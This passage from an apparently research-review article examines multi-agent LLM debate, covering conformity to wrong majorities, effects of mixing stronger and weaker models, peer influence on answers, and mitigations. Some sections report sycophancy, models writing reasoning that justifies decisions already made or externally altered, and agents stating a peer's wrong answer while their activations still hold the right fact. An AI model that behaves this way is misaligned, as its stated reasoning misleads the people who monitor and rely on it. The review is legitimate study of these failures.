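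Estornell and Liu prove that, as the number of similar responses grows, the interpretation they share overwhelms both the other responses and the question itself. Multiplying the responses together would be sound if they were independent evidence. But copies of one model often make the same mistake for the same reason, so multiplying their responses counts that mistake several times.

To test whether real models follow a majority, the researchers showed a model 11 responses to a question and varied how many argued for a chosen target answer. They used GPT-3.5 and small open models from the Llama and Mistral families. The more responses argued for the target, the more often the model gave it. On the arithmetic and misconception tests, the target was always wrong, so models that gave it were adopting an error. The researchers had instructed other agents to argue for the targets, so the experiment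 measures how easily a majority sways a model, not how often such majorities form on their own.

A majority can also be wrong from the start. In one of Estornell and Liu's examples, the models connect the song "Take Me Home, Country Roads" with West Virginia but treat West Virginia and Virginia as the same place, and all reach the same wrong answer. Because they share the error, debate only confirms it. Zhu and colleagues' data suggest that such shared errors are common. Before debating, five copies of Qwen gave 1.45 different answers on average, and five copies of Llama gave 1.92. On 21% of the questions with Qwen and 26% with Llama, none of the five started with the right answer. A vote cannot succeed on those questions, and a debate can succeed only if an agent finds the right answer while revising.

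Estornell and Liu propose three remedies to apply between rounds. Quality pruning keeps the responses most relevant to the question, and diversity pruning keeps responses that differ from each other. In misconception refutation, a model lists the errors in each response and then rewrites the response. With six GPT-3.5 agents on school-level exam questions, a single agent scored 73%, ordinary debate 74% and debate with all three remedies 79%.

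Refutation seems to account for most of the improvement. Alone, it scored 75% on the same questions, while diversity pruning alone scored 72%. Making agents less likely to follow the majority doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Diversity pruning made the models less likely to echo the majority in the experiment with planted answers, but with six Mistral agents, diversity pruning alone lowered the score from 65% to 58%.

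Their results don't show whether debate beats a plain vote, because they compare debate only with a single agent. A vote could produce about the same gain as their most impressive one, from 53% to 88% on arithmetic with GPT-3.5. If six agents each have a 53% chance of being right on every question and never make the same mistake, at least two are right 92% of the time, and two matching answers are enough to win the vote.

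*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) uses ideas from the physics of social behaviour to predict a tipping point in conformity, above which a group develops a collective bias. The tipping point depends on the models' initial bias and the randomness of their answers. The counting model has no tipping point.

### The case that debate is undersold

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) attribute debate's disappointing results to the goals agents are given. In competitive debate, two agents defend opposite answers before a judge, and each tries to win whether or not it is right. In consensus-seeking debate, such as Du and colleagues' procedure, agents tend to drop useful disagreements to reach agreement. Chen and colleagues propose a collaborative version in which agents supply evidence the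 other has missed, concede correct points and look for weaknesses in their own claims. Software checks that the agents' quotations match the source, and a judge decides.

Most of their experiments use pairs of different models, and the task is to find mistakes in GPT-4's responses. If a judge always sided with whichever agent was right, the pairs would make between 18% and 77% fewer errors than their better member alone. A judge can usually gain less from copies of one model, because they are more often wrong on the same cases.

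Chen and colleagues report F2, a score out of 100 that combines the share of real mistakes found with the share of flags that are correct, weighting the first more heavily. Competitive debate between GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 24.9, while the two models alone scored 82.2 and 74.1. The debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims, and the judge accepted them. Collaborative debate between GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B scored 83.5 over ten runs, 2.6 points more than the better model alone. With Llama as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini, the gain was 2.1 points.

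Those two gains come from the same two models with their roles exchanged, so they are less independent than they look. Consensus-seeking debate also beat the better single model in both cases, by 1.2 and 1.5 points, so the new instructions account for only about half of the improvement. Results varied more when the partners were of unequal strength. Collaborative debate compares more favourably with voting. When Chen and colleagues took a vote over repeated answers from both models, the score levelled off at about 82 after 28 calls and remained below that of collaborative debate.

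They also offer a proof that ranks collaborative debate first, consensus-seeking debate second and competitive debate last. The proof is weaker than it sounds because it compares competitive debate at its worst equilibrium, where the judge learns nothing from the arguments, with the other two at their best. It also assumes that collaborative agents want to give the judge useful information, but prompting them to do so doesn't guarantee that they will.

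None of this contradicts the martingale result, because different models with checked evidence fall outside its assumptions. On GSM8K, one of the tests where Choi and colleagues found a clear loss, the collaborative version didn't help. Qwen2.5-7B voting over its own repeated answers scored 90.4% to 91.4%, while collaborative debate between Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B scored 90.0% to 90.6% with the same number of calls. On the 30 much harder problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, debate did worse than Qwen alone with 4 and 8 calls but better with 16, solving six problems to Qwen's four.

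## A weaker model added to a stronger group

Copies of one model share many errors, so mixing different models seems like a way to improve a debate. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested this with three models of very unequal ability. Alone, GPT-4o-mini answered 93.2% of GSM8K's word problems correctly, Llama 3.1 8B 76.4% and Mistral 7B 34.2%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects, they scored 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0%, and on CommonsenseQA 74.8%, 57.0% and 41.6%.

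The researchers formed all ten possible groups of three agents. They followed Du and colleagues' procedure with two rounds of revision and prompted the agents to use the others' reasoning as additional advice. Each score is an average over five runs with 100 questions per test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by plain vote on the first answers and by majority vote after debate.

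| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
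| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |

Debate lowered 21 of the 30 scores and raised nine. All ten groups lost accuracy on CommonsenseQA and seven lost on MMLU, but six of the ten gained on GSM8K.

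Many of these changes are small compared with the noise. The standard errors of the group scores range from 0.7 to 3.9 points. For two Llamas and a Mistral on MMLU, they are 2.2 points before debate and 1.9 after. If the two scores were independent, their difference would have a standard error of √(2.2² + 1.9²) = 2.9 points, and the group's drop of 8.2 points would be 2.8 times that. The same group's drop of 8.0 points on CommonsenseQA is only 1.5 times its standard error, and the gain from 88.4% to 92.8% for one GPT and two Llamas is 2.1 times its standard error.

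By this measure, seven of the 30 changes (five losses and two gains) exceed two standard errors. Chance alone would produce one or two. The measure is probably too strict, because both votes come from the same debates and a hard batch of questions lowers both scores.

### The weaker agent's vote and its influence

Wynn and colleagues write that debate can lower accuracy even when stronger models outnumber weaker ones. Almost all of their evidence comes from the group of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent. When two GPT agents debated with one weaker agent, no score changed by more than its standard error.

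A group of three Llamas lost between 3.4 and 4.4 points by debating. When a Mistral replaced one of the Llamas, the group lost between 6.8 and 8.2 points, so about half of that loss would probably have occurred without the weaker model.

The Mistral also lowered this group's accuracy through its own vote, which did more harm than its influence on the other two agents. On MMLU, replacing a Llama with a Mistral lowered the accuracy of a plain vote, taken before any debate, from 61.6% to 51.8%. That 9.8-point drop accounts for most of the 14.2-point gap between the two groups after debate. The drop in the plain vote also accounts for more than half of the gap on the other two tests.

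The two clearest gains are both on GSM8K, in groups with a single GPT agent. But debate didn't bring any of the three groups with one GPT agent up to GPT's own score on any test. The gain to 92.8% only brought the group back to about the 93.2% that GPT scored alone.

The plain vote is also an odd baseline when one agent is much stronger than the rest. One GPT and two Mistrals scored 90.2% on GSM8K by plain vote. A correct majority needs at least one correct Mistral. Each Mistral is right 34.2% of the time, so at least one is right on at most 68.4% of questions. Most of the remaining points must therefore come from questions where all three agents gave different answers and the software chose GPT's. If reading each other's work makes the two Mistrals agree on a wrong number, they outvote GPT on questions where its answer would have been chosen in a plain vote.

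### Why a different model can help a vote and hurt a debate

Wynn and colleagues read Estornell and Liu's theory as predicting that debate should improve when models have diverse abilities, and they present their results as evidence against it. A simple example shows how diversity could help a vote but still hurt a debate.

Suppose two strong agents each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. Both are right on 70% of the questions, exactly one is right on 20%, and both are wrong on 10%. If a third agent joins and the group takes a majority vote, its vote affects the result only on the 20% where the other two disagree. If it is right on half of those, the group scores 80%, the same as one strong agent. If it is right on 60% of them, the group scores 82%, however badly the third agent does on the rest. A weaker model can therefore improve a vote if its errors differ enough from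 the strong agents' errors.

In a debate, the strong agents also see the third agent's arguments on questions where they agree with each other. Suppose the third agent is wrong on 30% of the questions both strong agents get right, and right on 20% of those both get wrong. It then argues for a wrong answer against two right agents on 21% of all questions, and for a right answer against two wrong agents on only 2%. If it persuades one of them a tenth of the time in both situations, the group loses 2.1 points and gains 0.2, a net loss that almost cancels the benefit of the third vote. To break even on these questions, the third agent would have to be about ten times as persuasive when it is right as when it is wrong.

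The example leaves out questions on which the strong agents disagree, and a good argument might settle those better than a third vote. It also treats all subjects alike, although an agent can check an arithmetic derivation line by line and has less to check in a common-sense question. This may be why most of the gains in the table are on GSM8K.

### Right answers given up

Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual answers from round to round. Most agents that started wrong stayed wrong. Among the agents that switched, more went from a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. Agents that had kept a right answer in the first round of debate were more likely to give it up in the second.

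These counts don't show that wrong arguments are more persuasive than right ones. Suppose 80 of 100 agents start with the right answer, and each agent has a 10% chance of switching between right and wrong. On average, eight agents would switch to a wrong answer and two to the right one, even though right and wrong arguments are equally persuasive. The experiment also didn't include agents that revised their answers alone, so some of the harmful changes may not have been caused by peers.

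To look for social influence, the researchers measured how often agents gave up a right answer depending on how many of their two peers shared it. Agents did so most often when neither peer agreed with them, and less often as agreement grew. The pattern varied a lot between models, and on GSM8K Llama gave up right answers far more often than GPT or Mistral did. Conformity could explain why agents with less support switched more often, but question difficulty could explain it more simply. An agent tends to be alone with a right answer on hard questions, where it may have been close to guessing and so more likely to change its answer whatever its peers said.

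The third test concerned sycophancy, a model's tendency to prefer answers that match the other party's beliefs over correct ones. Political scientists have found that small payments for correct answers reduce partisan bias in surveys. Wynn and colleagues therefore told the agents that they would receive a payoff of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that their goal was to maximise the total. This did not significantly reduce harmful changes, and in many cases they became more common.

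This result is weak evidence for or against sycophancy. The agents received no actual reward, and an agent trying to answer correctly will adopt a peer's answer if it finds the peer's argument convincing. The result still suggests that asking agents to care about correctness is not enough to keep them from adopting a peer's wrong answer.

### Weaker partners for a small judge

In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found a similar loss with somewhat newer small models and far more data. Their agents judged whether a student model's solution to a question was correct, given a reference answer. In the debates, three agents gave separate verdicts, then criticised and revised them for up to five rounds, stopping early if they all agreed. If they never agreed, the majority decided.

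| Judge or group | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B alone | 87.81% |
| Qwen3-1.7B alone | 85.96% |
| Qwen2.5-3B alone | 76.89% |
| These three models in debate | 84.52% |
| Three copies of Qwen3-4B in debate | 87.04% |

The mixed group did worse than Qwen3-4B alone and worse than Qwen3-1.7B, its second-best member. Debating with weaker partners lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 3.3 points, while debating with copies of itself lowered it by 0.8. Each score is based on 64,824 judgments and has a standard error below 0.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain these differences. But the study's voting panels used other models, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the weaker agents' votes and how much from their arguments.

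Among the copies of Qwen3-4B, the damage occurred when the first verdicts differed. In 35% to 40% of those cases, wrong peers persuaded an agent that had been right to change its verdict. That rate is high for a task that supplies the reference answer. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" gives agents little to examine, so a confident wrong verdict spreads easily.

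Laddha and colleagues found that voting hardly helped. They formed all ten panels of three from their five best judges, and the best panel scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. They attribute this to shared errors, using the variance formula behind the effective number of agents, with σ² equal to ε(1 − ε) for judges with error rate ε. They suggest that judges with less correlated errors might do better. The formula also shows that adding weaker judges can raise the variance even if their errors are less correlated. If new members lower the error correlation ρ from 0.8 to 0.5 but raise the average error rate from 10% to 15%, the variance for three judges rises from 0.078 to 0.085, and the panel is also wrong more often on average.

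### Mixed groups that did well

Mixing models has worked better when the members were closer in ability. *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combined ChatGPT-3.5, Bard and Gemini Pro. On 460 deduction problems, the three models scored between 70.0% and 74.1% alone, while two designs for mixed discussion scored 80.3% and 79.8%. The weaker models improved from round to round as they read Gemini Pro's answers. Gemini Pro's accuracy fell in the second round and then recovered.

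Much of the advantage disappeared once the prompt included a worked example. Gemini Pro alone then scored 79.8% on the deduction problems, while the mixed groups scored 81.1% and 82.0%. Averaged over three tests, Gemini Pro scored 78.6% and the groups scored 78.4% and 78.7%. With or without the example, both groups did worse than Gemini Pro alone on common-sense questions, in line with the losses on CommonsenseQA.

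*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mixed groups with groups of identical agents, using models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In standard debate on three text tests, the mixed group averaged 72.9%, matching the best group of identical agents, while the worst identical group averaged 63.6%. Across three debate designs, on text and on questions with images, the mixed group beat the best identical group in only one of six comparisons. Mixing therefore gives a developer some protection against choosing a weak model, but little benefit if they already know which model suits the task.

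Of these five studies, *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) reports the largest gains and uses the newest models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its agents solve logic puzzles in which they must work out which players always tell the truth, which always lie and which may do either. They first assign a role to every player, then discuss the players one at a time and revise their answers. A majority vote decides each role, and a supervisor model such as GPT-5 breaks ties.

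Debate raised the share of fully solved puzzles from 17.3% to 69.3% on puzzles with four players, and from 3.3% to 36.0% on those with eight. The supervisor doesn't account for all of this gain, because the individual agents' accuracy also rose, by 42 and 22 points respectively. But these gains are relative to the agents' first attempts, and going through a puzzle player by player might also help an agent working alone, so they don't measure the value of peers.

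Wu and colleagues found that the strength of a team's members mattered most. Teams of strong models did best, and when all the agents were weak, changing the order or length of the debate made almost no difference. They also found a modest benefit from diversity among strong models. However, they compared three copies of GPT-5-nano with a team of GPT-5-nano, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so some of that benefit may come from better members. Larger teams were more accurate, but they enlarged the team by adding the strongest agent, so this result is little evidence about the effect of adding an average or weak one.

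Weak agents had trouble correcting a mistake shared by the majority. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started a round in a wrong majority, it ended with the right answer in as few as 3.6% of cases. The figures for GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were 30.0% and 34.4%. Good arguments did not always help weaker agents either. In the eight-player puzzles, when GPT-5-mini gave reasoning that another model rated as sound, its teammates ended up right 80% of the time, compared with 93% when the weaker GPT-4.1-mini did so. Wu and colleagues conclude that weaker models are worse at recognising a good argument. The agents in a mixed group that most need correction may therefore be the least able to use it.

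### What goes wrong in failed debates

Li and colleagues sorted by hand a random sample of 100 failed debates from their benchmark. In 65, the agents reinforced each other's wrong assumptions, which the researchers call collective delusion. In 17, a right answer came up during the debate but was not chosen at the end. In the remaining 18, either an agent with the right answer gave in to a wrong consensus, or the discussion deteriorated through repetition or a breakdown in format.

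At most 18% of the failures were classed as an agent with the right answer conforming to a group with the wrong one. The 65% probably includes many errors that the agents shared from the start, since agents can reinforce a wrong assumption they all hold. A sample of failures also includes questions that no member could have answered alone, so these figures don't measure how much harm debating did.

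Wang and colleagues described two of these problems in 2024. In a judge mistake, the agents disagree and the judge picks a wrong answer. In wrong answer propagation, an agent drops its right answer for a wrong consensus and helps spread the wrong answer. They called propagation the most common mistake, even in discussions where most of the first answers were right. This seems to conflict with the later count, perhaps because the two teams examined different failures. Wang and colleagues studied discussions that failed on questions a single agent had answered correctly, where passed-on errors are bound to be more common than in a sample of all failures.

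## What in a peer's message changes a model's answer

Many debate experiments include no agents that revise alone, so they cannot separate the influence of peers from the effect of reconsidering the question. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) adds a control called reflection, in which agents work on the same questions for the same number of rounds as the debating agents, but each sees only the question and its own previous response.

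The test has 2,400 questions, split equally among knowledge and reasoning, moral and political values, and safety, such as whether to comply with a harmful request. Of these, 1,700 have a reference answer. The other 700 include questions like whether legislators should face term limits, where a changed answer shows influence but not error. Each group had three copies of the same small open model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma-4-E4B). In the debates, all three agents read each other's messages for three rounds.

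A different experiment confirms that a peer's message causes harmful changes that a second attempt alone does not. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, had one agent send a draft answer to another that held its own evidence. On a test of writing database queries, GPT-4o-mini lost 17 right answers when it saw the message and two when it made the same number of attempts without it. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost nine with the message and none without it. Across five receiving models and five tests, the receivers gave up 11.1% of the answers they would otherwise have got right. In 77 of the 82 harmful changes the researchers inspected, the receiver had copied the sender's exact wrong answer.

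### Answers that change before any reasoning

To find out when an answer changes, Batra and colleagues collected responses in which an agent's final answer differed from its previous one. They cut off the agent's written reasoning at various points, added the opening of the final-answer line, and checked which option the model rated most probable. In the earliest test, the agent had read its peers' messages but had written nothing. The table shows how often this forced answer already matched the agent's final answer.

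| Model and text before the forced answer | Debate | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no text | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama, no text | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma, no text | 48.5% | 12.6% |
| Qwen, neutral filler | 62.9% | 15.6% |
| Qwen, reasoning about another question | 52.6% | 48.0% |

Changes of answer in debate tend to appear earlier than those in reflection, though the difference is much smaller on Llama. Agents that kept their old answer gave it immediately in 97% to 99% of cases, so forcing an early answer does not simply produce random answers.

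The filler was one neutral sentence, repeated to fill the space. It recovered almost as many of the changed answers as no text did, so the early answers do not depend on how much text separates reading from answering. Batra and colleagues write in their introduction that neutral filler does not recover the changed answers, but their own results contradict this.

Reasoning about another question nearly eliminated the difference between debate and reflection. About two thirds of that change came from a rise in the reflection figure, from 22.3% to 48.0%, and the rest from a fall in the debate figure. The rise may be due to how the researchers selected the responses, because every agent in the sample was going to abandon its old answer. Many questions also have only two options, and on those, anything that weakens the agent's preference for its old answer makes the forced answer match the new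 one.

Batra and colleagues conclude that in many debate turns the written reasoning elaborates on a decision the agent has already made. That fits about two thirds of the answer changes on Qwen and about half on the other two models, while the remaining changes developed as the agent wrote. The test excluded questions with numerical answers, where working through the steps probably matters most.

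An agent that changes its answer early hasn't necessarily copied its peer without thinking. A peer's message usually contains the new answer and an argument for it, while an agent reflecting alone has to find both. If the peer's argument is good, the agent could follow it to the new answer without writing any reasoning of its own.

Misleading reasoning may still change a model's answer even when that answer could be predicted before the reasoning began. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) predicted the final answers of five small models from their internal activations before the models wrote any reasoning. The predictions were good on three of four tasks and weakest on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning helped accuracy most. But when the researchers replaced the models' reasoning with a misleading version, each of the five models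 changed more than half of its right answers on a task about spotting anachronisms.

An agent's written reasoning is a poor record of why it changed its answer. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) altered models' internal activations to change their decisions about using a tool. In their written reasoning, the models often justified the altered decision instead of resisting it. A debating agent's explanation for agreeing with a peer could be a similar justification.

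### The answer and the argument

Batra and colleagues also took peers' messages apart. They measured how strongly an agent preferred the peer's answer Y to its own previous answer X:

m = log p(Y) − log p(X)

Here p is the probability the model gives to each answer, and the logarithm is natural. On Qwen, the peer's answer alone raised m by 0.59, the reasoning alone raised it by 1.31, and the full message raised it by 1.95. These shifts multiply the odds in favour of the peer's answer by 1.8, 3.7 and 7.0. If an agent gave its own answer 80% and the peer's 20%, the answer alone would raise the peer's answer to 31% and the reasoning alone would raise it to 48%. The full message would raise it to 64%, making it the more probable answer.

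By this measure, reasoning accounts for 69% of the combined effect of answer and reasoning on Qwen and 60% on Gemma. On values questions, the only ones with figures for all three models, its share is between 66% and 70%. The study's abstract describes the effects of answers and reasoning as model-dependent, while the introduction says more firmly that reasoning has more influence. Every reported comparison supports the introduction's claim.

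How the effects of a peer's answer and reasoning combine depends on the model. On Qwen, the two separate effects add up to almost exactly the effect of the full message. On Llama, their sum is 0.69 lower than the full message's effect, so the answer and reasoning have more effect together than separately. On Gemma, the sum is 0.43 higher, which suggests that the answer and reasoning partly duplicate each other. The full message also shifts Gemma much more than the other two models, by 5.23.

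The share of influence attributed to reasoning is probably too high, because the reasoning-only message left out only the final-answer line. An argument that ends with "so the total is 42" still reveals the answer.

Experiments that count changed answers find a larger role for the answer alone. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 500 cases chosen because the model was easy to sway on them. GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer in 64.4% of cases when it saw only the peer's position, and in 87.0% when the peer added wrong reasoning specific to the question. Gong and colleagues found that changing a message's stated conclusion, but not the rest of its reasoning, had a significant effect in four of nine combinations of model and test.

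Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from seven providers judge whether pieces of code were correct. One round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 43% to about 94%. When the models saw each other's verdicts but not the reasons for them, the rise was 91.5% as large.

These results are compatible with those of Batra and colleagues, because a small push is enough to change a hesitant agent's answer. If the agent in the example above preferred its own answer by only 60% to 40%, seeing the peer's bare answer would raise the peer's answer from 40% to 55%, enough to make the agent switch. Seeing the reasoning too would raise it further, but the count of changed answers would be the same.

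### Who the message comes from

The same words can affect an agent differently depending on who appears to have written them. Batra and colleagues swapped the text labelled as the agent's own previous opinion with the text labelled as a peer's. In another experiment, they described the peer as a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table shows how far each change moved the agent's preference towards the text or peer in question, on the same logarithmic scale as before.

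| Change in the label | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own text instead of a peer's | 0.75 | 1.09 | 1.30 |
| Strong track record instead of poor | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.91 |
| Professor instead of member of the public | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.79 |

The agents gave more weight to whatever text carried their own label. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt had almost no effect, with shifts of about 0.03 or less. An experiment in *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) also suggests that an agent's earlier answer can make it less likely to change its answer. Three scripted peers gave the same wrong answer to factual questions. Qwen3.5-4B adopted the wrong answer on 8% of the questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89% when the researchers hid it.

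*When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debates in which the prompt labelled each response as the agent's own or a peer's with debates in which it did not. The labels made agents more likely to side with the peer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test. When Qwen2.5-32B agents disagreed on medical questions, they adopted the peer's answer 80% of the time with labels and 51% without.

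The two studies may conflict because they took their measurements at different times. Batra and colleagues measured an agent's preference before it wrote any reasoning, while Choi and colleagues counted agents' final answers. An agent could favour its own text at first and then reason its way to the peer's answer, but neither study tests this. The choice of models does not explain the conflict, since Llama 3.1 8B gave opposite results in the two studies.

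A peer's stated track record mattered more than its professional status in all three models. Status had a large effect only on Gemma, where it was still less than half the effect of track record. A peer described as a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description, by 0.20 on Qwen, 0.99 on Llama and 0.97 on Gemma. Trusting a source with a good record is sensible, but the agents could not check the description, so a false claim of reliability could help an error spread.

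Evidence on other labels is mixed. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) reports that models give human experts' judgments more weight than those of other language models. But Gong and colleagues detected no difference in effect between messages presented as a teammate's work, as unverified output from a tool, or with no source at all. Some newer models still defer to rank. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an audit task in which a colleague challenges the model's estimate. Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku and some other models changed their estimates significantly more when the colleague was a senior partner than when the colleague was a peer. The difference was not significant for Claude Opus or in four of five GPT-6 settings.

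Batra and colleagues also blocked attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier text, to test how a peer's message reaches the model's decision. This removed all of the message's effect on Llama and Gemma but only 80% of it on Qwen, where most layers carry information forward by another route. Tools that track only attention would therefore miss part of a peer's influence on models like Qwen.

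### Why accuracy and unanimous errors can rise together

In Batra and colleagues' experiments, debate was slightly more accurate than a plain vote on the first answers. Accuracy rose from 88.0% to 89.2% with Qwen and by 1.2 points with Gemma. Llama's gain of 0.5 points was too small to distinguish from zero. These figures cover only questions with a non-numerical reference answer, so they leave out arithmetic, where Choi and colleagues had earlier found the largest losses. They also exclude questions with unreadable answers. With those included, the gain appeared to be about three points, because more of the first answers than later ones were unreadable, and each counted against the vote.

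Llama's accuracy rose from 73.9% to 78.1% on safety questions but fell from 75.7% to 71.6% on knowledge questions.

Unanimous wrong answers increased much more clearly. They were more common in debate than in reflection by 3.1 percentage points on Qwen, 3.6 on Gemma and 7.4 on Llama, where they rose from 11.8% to 19.2%. A group can be right more often and also unanimously wrong more often, because debate turns split votes into unanimous ones. Suppose that three agents answer 100 questions:

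| First answers | Questions | Unanimously right after debate | Unanimously wrong after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Two right, one wrong | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| One right, two with the same wrong answer | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| All three with the same wrong answer | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 81 | 19 |

The group's vote is right on 80 of 100 questions before debate and 81 after, but unanimous errors rise from 8 to 19. Before debate, someone who checked only the 32 split votes would have found 12 of the 20 errors. After debate every vote is unanimous, so disagreement can no longer help a checker find the 19 errors.

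Almost exactly this happened with Shu's judges. Before debate, their majority was wrong on 24 of 291 pieces of code, with 16 of those votes split and 8 unanimous. After three rounds, it was wrong on 22, all unanimously, and accuracy had risen from 91.8% to 92.4%. These cases were easier than average because Shu excluded any piece of code for which a judge's response was unreadable, and the judges had disagreed more often on the excluded pieces.

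The first majority usually wins in both the example and the experiments. In Batra and colleagues' experiments, groups that began with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. When the first majority was wrong, debate ended in unanimous agreement on its answer 76% of the time for both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama in reflection.

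Agents often end up agreeing on a wrong answer even when they start out disagreeing. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), the agents gave different first answers to 1,963 questions. After three rounds, they agreed on a wrong answer to 469 of them (23.9%).

Peers are not always necessary for this kind of convergence. When Shu asked the judges to reconsider without showing them anything from the others, the share of unanimous verdicts still rose from 43.2% to 83.6%. But in Batra and colleagues' experiments, only about 36% of the groups that began with a disagreement were unanimous after twelve rounds of reflection without contact, compared with 94% to 99% after twelve rounds of debate. One possible reason for the difference is that Batra and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1.0, which keeps some randomness in every round, while Shu used a temperature of 0.

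### How much independence is left

Batra and colleagues measured how independently the three agents in a group still succeeded and failed, using the formula for the effective number of agents. On questions where the agents had disagreed at first, three debating agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent ones after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for three reflecting agents. Most of the agreement forms early, so a shorter debate would not prevent much of the loss of independence. In Shu's experiment, 93% of the rise in unanimity over three rounds came in the first round.

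A low value doesn't by itself mean that debate did harm. If the one agent with the right answer convinced the other two every time, the group would count as a single agent. But their agreement wouldn't be evidence that three agents had reached the answer separately.

An agent can also switch to its peers' answer while its activations still represent information that points to its old one. Ni and Zou used questions that depend on an unstated fact, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Their scripted peers might all answer "Rome", and nobody mentioned Spain. In three of four models, the activations of agents that gave in still clearly represented the right country, or the equivalent fact for other questions. This was true of all four models when the researchers hid the agent's earlier answer. Ni and Zou do not call this a hidden belief, because a model can work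 out "Spain" from the question while it answers "Rome".

Much of the dependence between agents exists before they communicate. On all questions with a reference answer, three debating agents were worth 1.07 independent ones after three rounds. Agents that only reflected were already worth only 1.27 on Gemma, 1.31 on Qwen and 1.62 on Llama, because copies of one model tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Using different models only partly reduces this dependence. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine judge models was worth about 2.2 independent votes, and that adding more such judges could not raise the total above about 2.6.

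## Attempts to block harmful influence and keep useful correction

Making agents harder to persuade can stop them from adopting each other's mistakes, but it can also stop them from correcting their own. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) measures both effects. Resistance is the rate at which a model keeps a right answer when its peers give a wrong one. Receptivity is the rate at which it corrects a wrong answer when its peers give the right one. As the title suggests, safeguards that raise resistance tend to lower receptivity.

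Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often each situation occurs. If a agents start right and face wrong peers, and b agents start wrong and face right peers, a safeguard changes the number of right answers by

a × (rise in resistance) − b × (fall in receptivity)

Suppose a safeguard raises resistance to harmful influence by 20 percentage points and lowers receptivity to useful correction by 15. If a = 100 right answers are exposed to harmful influence and b = 50 wrong answers are exposed to useful correction, the safeguard preserves 20 right answers and blocks 7.5 corrections on average. If a = 50 and b = 100, it preserves 10 right answers and blocks 15 corrections.

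### Separating peer influence from second thoughts

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* gives the most detailed count of both kinds of change. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. They disagreed on 1,048, and the researchers followed up 1,040 of these, which gave 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent then answered again, always starting from its own first answer, under three conditions: seeing nothing from its peers, seeing only their answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

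Agents changed 37.0% of their answers without peer information, 46.9% after seeing peers' answers and 50.6% after seeing both answers and reasoning. In 1,342 of the 2,436 changes in the answers-only condition, the agent also changed its answer when revising alone. The researchers count a change as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers. This happened in 960 (29.3%) of the 3,277 pairs where the agent had kept its answer when alone.

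Solo revision is an imperfect control because GPT-4o's answers vary even at a temperature of 0. On the GPQA science questions, identical calls gave different answers 22.4% of the time. An agent that kept its answer in one solo revision might have changed it in another, so some of the 960 changes may be due to chance.

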